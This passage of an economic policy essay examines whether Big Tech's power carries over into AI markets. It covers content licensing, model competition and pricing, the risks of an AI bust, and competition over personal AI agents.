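While the courts deal with Google's past conduct, publishers are trying to sell their work to AI companies. Radsch and Karina Montoya studied this market in *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a 2026 report for the Open Markets Institute. They drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, content creators and licensing startups, according to the institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

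The report divides the market into three tiers. In the top tier, large publishers negotiate confidential deals directly with AI companies. At first, readers of AI answers were much more likely to click through to publishers with such deals than to others. Radsch writes for Brookings that this advantage had nearly vanished by the end of 2025, as click-through rates from AI systems fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

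The middle tier consists of companies that connect publishers with AI developers. Some charge a developer each time its crawler visits a page, while others try to estimate how much an article contributed to an answer and pay accordingly. TollBit charges publishers nothing, while ProRata takes 50 percent. Radsch worries that Big Tech will buy these startups or use its own AI products to bring buyers to competing marketplaces.

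Most publishers are in the bottom tier and get nothing. Many are local or publish in languages other than English, and they rarely have the staff to negotiate or the money to sue.

Radsch says publishers are in a "double bind" because AI products take away their readers, which makes them more dependent on licensing income, while the companies that make those products increasingly run the licensing market. She says Google and Microsoft do both. However, the marketplaces she mentions belong to Microsoft and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company outside the five Big Tech firms, and she expects Amazon to join them. Her description therefore fits Microsoft better than Google, even though Google sends publishers far more readers and so has more power to take them away.

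Radsch told The Capitol Forum that Google once crawled two pages for every visitor it sent to a site, and now crawls 13 to 16. She put Anthropic's figure as high as 73,000. That number comes from Cloudflare, which published it in mid-2025 and sells tools for controlling crawlers. These ratios do not measure lost readers, because they also rise when a company crawls more pages. If Google crawled eight times as many pages and sent the same number of visitors, its ratio would rise from 2 to 16. Radsch also endorsed an estimate that publishers lose $2 billion a year, but attributed it only to "industry estimates".

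Radsch and Montoya want laws requiring AI companies to pay set rates for content, as some music licensing systems do. Radsch would let publishers opt out and negotiate their own deals. The report's proposals also include collective bargaining, which could solve the problem of one newspaper opting out alone. AI companies would have to disclose what content they use and what they pay, trace which sources contributed to an answer, and include small and local publishers in the payments.

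### Substitutes for data and the cost of paying for it

Abbott and Marar argue in a Mercatus Center paper that developers can replace much of the data that incumbents hold. Radsch's research on licensing partly supports them. She found that exclusive deals between content owners and AI developers are "extraordinarily rare", and she accepts that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while this remains true. If OpenAI and Google can both license the same newspaper's articles, neither can use them to shut out the other.

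Reddit made $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI, so neither had exclusive rights to its data. But it blocked other search engines' crawlers, which left Google as the only search engine with access to its site. Radsch adds that contracts can limit competition without formal exclusivity, for example by giving publishers credits for one company's AI tools. Secret terms also make it harder for publishers to compare offers. These are reasonable concerns about how a deal could favor an incumbent, but they don't show how often this happens.

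Radsch's argument about data is stronger for what Google learns from its users than for the content it licenses. A developer can license news from many publishers, but it cannot buy a comparable record of what billions of people search for and click on. Mehta's order that Google share some of that data suggests that he also thought competitors would have trouble replacing it.

Radsch's proposed remedies are meant to help publishers, but they might also protect Google from competition. If every developer must pay for content, Google can afford it more easily than a startup can. Radsch recognizes this risk and proposes size thresholds modeled on the European Union's category of Very Large Online Platforms, which face stricter rules than smaller services.

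Radsch also argues that the current system already favors rich companies, which can afford copyright lawsuits. A licensing marketplace could give small developers lawful access to content without needing a large negotiating team. She says even OpenAI has only a couple of people making deals with publishers.

Thresholds that exempt small developers would help them compete but leave publishers unpaid for some uses of their work. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when a large company buys a small developer whose model was trained on content the developer never had to pay for.

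## New AI companies, falling prices and the case for disruption

In November 2026, the companies with the most data and compute did not have the best AI models, although Radsch's argument suggests they should. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on Big Tech for computing power, but critics see their success as evidence that AI is disrupting the incumbents.

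### Entry, prices and use

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, reports that the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

A simple count gives a struggling startup the same weight as OpenAI, so the OECD also looks at which models a sensible buyer might choose. It scores each model's quality on common benchmarks and compares the score with the price per token (a word or part of a word). The best models available at each price form what it calls the AI Economic Frontier. A model drops off the frontier when a competitor offers better quality at the same price. Over three years, the number of developers on the frontier rose from two to eight, including both Big Tech firms and newcomers from the United States and China. They usually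 stay on it for only a few months.

Prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, after adjusting for quality. This alone doesn't prove that competition is strong, because even a monopolist usually cuts its price when its costs fall. The rapid turnover at the frontier is better evidence of competition. Customers' bills may rise even as prices fall, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80 percent and a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

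Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also push prices down. The best ones are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. A business that finds OpenAI too expensive can run one of these models instead, if it can do without the latest advances. It still needs chips and often rents them from a cloud company. Open-weight models therefore increase competition between model developers much more than between cloud companies.

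Far fewer companies have large numbers of users. ChatGPT had about 75 percent of the American market for AI chatbots in December 2025, according to figures cited in Barnett's *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). But ChatGPT is a newcomer, and some of its growth may have taken business from Google. In May 2025, Apple executives attributed a fall in searches through Safari, Apple's browser, to the growing use of AI tools such as ChatGPT and Perplexity.

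Newcomers can also raise money from investors other than cloud providers. *'Aftermath' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and raised $119.5 billion. That is many times what Amazon and Google had invested in the company by the start of 2025.

### Barnett's case against monopoly leverage

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks competition authorities are wrong to investigate AI partnerships before anyone can show that the partnerships have done harm. He named his article after a film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

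Barnett lists the leading suppliers in each layer in the United States as of August 2025. He names four cloud providers, eight independent developers of general-purpose models, six large technology companies with their own models, and dozens of companies that make applications. Concentration seems to decline closer to the user, and no layer has only one supplier. But Barnett counts companies, not their sales, and presents the count only as anecdotal evidence.

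Barnett estimates that investors had put $98.7 billion into the independent model developers, and he infers that the need for capital does not keep newcomers out. This goes too far, since a few companies may be able to afford costs that stop everyone else. Barnett himself describes model development as highly capital-intensive and cites estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its low costs, had actually spent about $500 million on development and infrastructure.

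He also draws on his 2024 article, *Illusions of Dominance*, which disputes the assumption that digital platforms have lasting market power. Nokia and BlackBerry led the mobile phone market until the iPhone and Android overtook them. Microsoft Office lost users to Google's free alternatives. The share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71 percent in 2014–2015 to 32 percent in 2022.

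These examples show that products can lose their lead quickly, but they are less useful against an argument about Big Tech as a group. Nokia and BlackBerry lost to Apple and Google, and Microsoft lost office users to Google. While Facebook was losing teenagers, the share of teenagers using Instagram, which Meta also owns, rose from 52 to 62 percent.

The main theory Barnett disputes is monopoly leverage, the antitrust term for the move from old markets into new ones that Radsch describes. Chicago school economists and lawyers objected that a monopolist often gains nothing from such a move. Suppose customers will pay at most $100 for an AI service that needs cloud computing and a model, and competing developers supply the model for $30. A cloud monopolist can already charge $70 for its part. If it drives out the developers and supplies the model itself, it can charge the full $100 but must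 spend $30 on the model, so it still keeps $70.

Barnett accepts that the objection does not always hold. A firm might benefit from shutting out an equally efficient rival if newcomers would then have to enter two markets at once. In the US case against Microsoft, decided on appeal in 2001, the government argued that Netscape's web browser threatened Windows because it could become a rival platform for software. Microsoft included its own browser with Windows at no extra charge and used contracts to keep Netscape out of the main distribution channels. Barnett considers the government's theory of harm coherent.

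He thinks it fits Microsoft and OpenAI poorly. In his view, they have divided the work efficiently, with Microsoft supplying capital and computers and OpenAI developing the models. Google is a harder case for him because a chatbot could replace a search engine, so Google might want to hold back rival chatbots even if it never made money from its own. Judge Mehta's remedies partly address this risk.

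Barnett is closer to Radsch on content. He believes AI developers have infringed copyright on a large scale, and he wants stronger enforcement so that creators get paid. He expects licensing markets to develop once creators have that protection, while Radsch thinks Big Tech would control those markets unless there are further rules.

### Whether AI will follow search and social media

A market tips when one firm gets so far ahead that its rivals can no longer catch up. In *Contested Ground* (2025), Andrea Asoni, Chiara Farronato, Matteo Foschi and Oliver Latham ask whether generative AI is likely to tip as search and social media did. Farronato teaches at Harvard Business School, and the other three work for Charles River Associates, an economic consulting firm. They examined the economics of AI products, tracked hundreds of acquisitions and surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025, according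 to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*

They give several reasons to expect more competition this time. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, but someone who uses a chatbot to draft a letter gains little from other people using it. Conversations with chatbots are complex, so it is harder to use them to improve a product than it was to use clicks on search results. Each answer also uses costly compute and energy, which gives companies a reason to charge, and a newcomer can undercut a paid product more easily than a free one.

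In the survey, nearly 90 percent of the business leaders said their organizations used generative AI. Most used several products, often combining ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude and Gemini, which makes it easier for them to leave any one supplier. However, Copilot has relied on OpenAI's models, so a company that used both ChatGPT and Copilot may have depended on only one model developer. The survey is also 18 months old and does not cover consumers, who may have less reason to compare products.

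Farronato and her co-authors found that concentration varies by layer. About 1,600 firms make applications, while chips and computing infrastructure are highly concentrated. The researchers do not regard every expansion from one layer into another as a threat. Nvidia's work with CoreWeave, for example, helped create a competitor to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

Their point about feedback directly challenges Radsch's view that user data keeps incumbents ahead. But it concerns what developers can learn from chatbot conversations. Google also learns from ordinary searches, where the older, simpler feedback loop still works.

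### Companies that supply AI and companies that use it

AI could make retail or banking more competitive even if a few companies supply all the AI. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, studies competition among the companies that use AI. In its economic model, any firm can adopt AI if it pays a fixed cost, which large firms can afford more easily.

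Suppose AI costs a firm $1 million a year to set up and maintain, and saves 5 percent of its other costs. Only firms with more than $20 million in other costs will benefit. If AI improves and the saving rises to 10 percent, the threshold falls to $10 million. Large firms that already use AI then save more and can take customers from their rivals, but some smaller firms also start using it and can win customers back.

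When few firms use AI, the gains to large firms matter more, so industries become more concentrated. Once enough smaller firms adopt it, concentration falls. The turning point in the model is an adoption rate of about 15 percent. The current American rate is about 18 percent, which implies that wider adoption should now make industries less concentrated.

The researchers compared this prediction with data on listed companies, using job advertisements that mention AI skills as a sign of adoption. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where AI hiring grew faster also became more concentrated. An increase of one standard deviation in AI hiring was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the leading firm's share of sales. Between 2019 and 2025, the relationship was close to zero. This weakening is consistent with the model, but the relationship has not yet turned negative.

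Markups, the gap between a firm's prices and its costs, continued to rise with AI use in both periods. In the model, this happens when cheaper AI lowers a firm's costs and the firm keeps part of the saving. Customers might therefore benefit little even if the industry they buy from becomes less concentrated.

The model can't be used to test Radsch's claim about the companies that supply AI, because it is built on the assumption that there are many of them, each with a different product, and that new ones can enter at a cost. It contains no equivalent of Google or Amazon. A small accounting firm could use AI to take clients from a large one even if both pay the same supplier for the same AI model.

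### How early rivalry could end

The OECD is much less optimistic about hardware, cloud services and data than about models. It reports that Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023, and that three providers had 74 percent of the cloud market. New chipmakers need a long time to develop their products, and customers have already built their software around existing chips. On data, the OECD worries about exclusive partnerships and, like Radsch, about feedback from users. It expects the risks to grow, and points out that competition in search and social media also eroded gradually.

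Big Tech companies can also profit from a new technology without making the best version of it. In *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the AI Now Institute identifies demand for cloud services as the quickest route to profit from AI. It also expects the giants to be wealthy enough to survive losses that smaller companies could not.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks the early internet is a warning. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes how Big Tech companies benefited from open standards and then built closed services on top of them. At a Brookings event in December 2025, Wheeler said three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). That seems high compared with Epoch AI's estimate that the top five owners had 71 percent.

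Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A developer that has promised to pay for years of computing power must keep paying even if its sales disappoint. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote*, reports that Anthropic's listing documents show $265.6 billion in fixed computing payments. That is more than twice what the listing raised. If investors lost interest in AI, a company in this position might have to sell itself or accept harsh terms from its suppliers.

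A crash would hurt Big Tech as well. In late October 2026 the Nasdaq fell 2.9 percent after Amazon reported more than $77 billion in capital spending for one quarter, over twice its cash flow, according to Linford's *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers*. But Amazon has a store and a cloud business that serve customers with no interest in AI, while Anthropic has no comparable second business.

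A rival could not take control of Anthropic by buying its shares on the market, because its seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of ordinary shareholders' votes through a single special share. The co-founders could still agree to a sale, or a larger company could hire much of the staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

Earlier busts had some benefits because others could use what the failed companies had built. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy doubt this would happen as widely with AI. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, they argue that today's infrastructure owners are better placed to keep the gains. They see open-weight models as a possible exception, since other developers could keep using them after a crash.

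### Who will control AI agents

AI agents can plan and carry out tasks for their users, such as comparing insurance policies or booking a restaurant. They could weaken Google's hold on search by giving people another way to find things online, or strengthen it if people choose Google's agent because it already works with their email and phone.

The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, warns that AI agents could concentrate economic and political power in a few companies. It is separate from Radsch and Montoya's similarly titled report on content licensing. George Colville, who co-wrote the new report, sets out its argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*.

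Colville writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026. He thinks the Big Tech companies among them have an advantage because they can connect their agents to products that people already use. Google's Gemini assistant draws on 29 Google products, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Android. Microsoft's Copilot draws on 18, including Windows, Outlook and LinkedIn. Someone who asks an independent agent to plan a trip may first have to give it access to a calendar and an inbox that Google controls.

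If one or two companies came to dominate, Colville expects them to charge merchants high commissions and to favor businesses that pay for better placement. They might also use what they know about people to set individual prices, or influence which political news people see. These are predictions about products that are only a few months old. When the French competition authority studied the sector in July 2026, agents that could handle purchases were not yet available in France.

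The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers. Owning products that people use every day has evidently not been enough to secure a leading position. Microsoft is not among the three despite all its business software, and Apple is still struggling to improve its assistant, Siri.

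Still, 84 percent is a large share for three companies in a market with many developers. The authority defines agents broadly, including tools for writing text and making images, so the figure probably reflects the popularity of chatbots more than of agents that run errands. It also predates the wave of personal agents that worries Colville. Mistral AI, Perplexity and xAI are also in the market, and any of them could gain from the shift to agents if people can easily switch.

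Bostoen and Krämer (2025) distinguish two dangers in *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, a report on the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. The more immediate danger is that existing gatekeepers hold back other companies' AI agents, for example by limiting what those agents can do on a phone. The more distant one is that an agent becomes a gatekeeper itself and steers customers toward some businesses over others.

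Only the first would clearly support Radsch's argument that old power carries over into AI. It should also be fairly easy to observe, because developers can test whether their agents get the same access to Android or Windows as Google's or Microsoft's. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed measures to open Android to rivals. If independent agents get equal access and people still prefer Google's, Google may have the better product.

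The second danger could come from OpenAI or Anthropic. In *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group often critical of antitrust intervention, warns that the European rules reflect a Big Tech-centered view of digital markets and could soon be out of date. Wheeler and Asad Ramzanali (2026) also look beyond Big Tech in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*. They argue that control of the infrastructure behind AI applications will determine whether entrepreneurs or a few powerful firms shape those applications.

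Some rules would make sense whether Big Tech or newer AI companies win. In an earlier Open Markets report, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard proposes that agents should either act on behalf of their users or make clear when they are working for a company. Such a rule could apply to agents from both OpenAI and Google.
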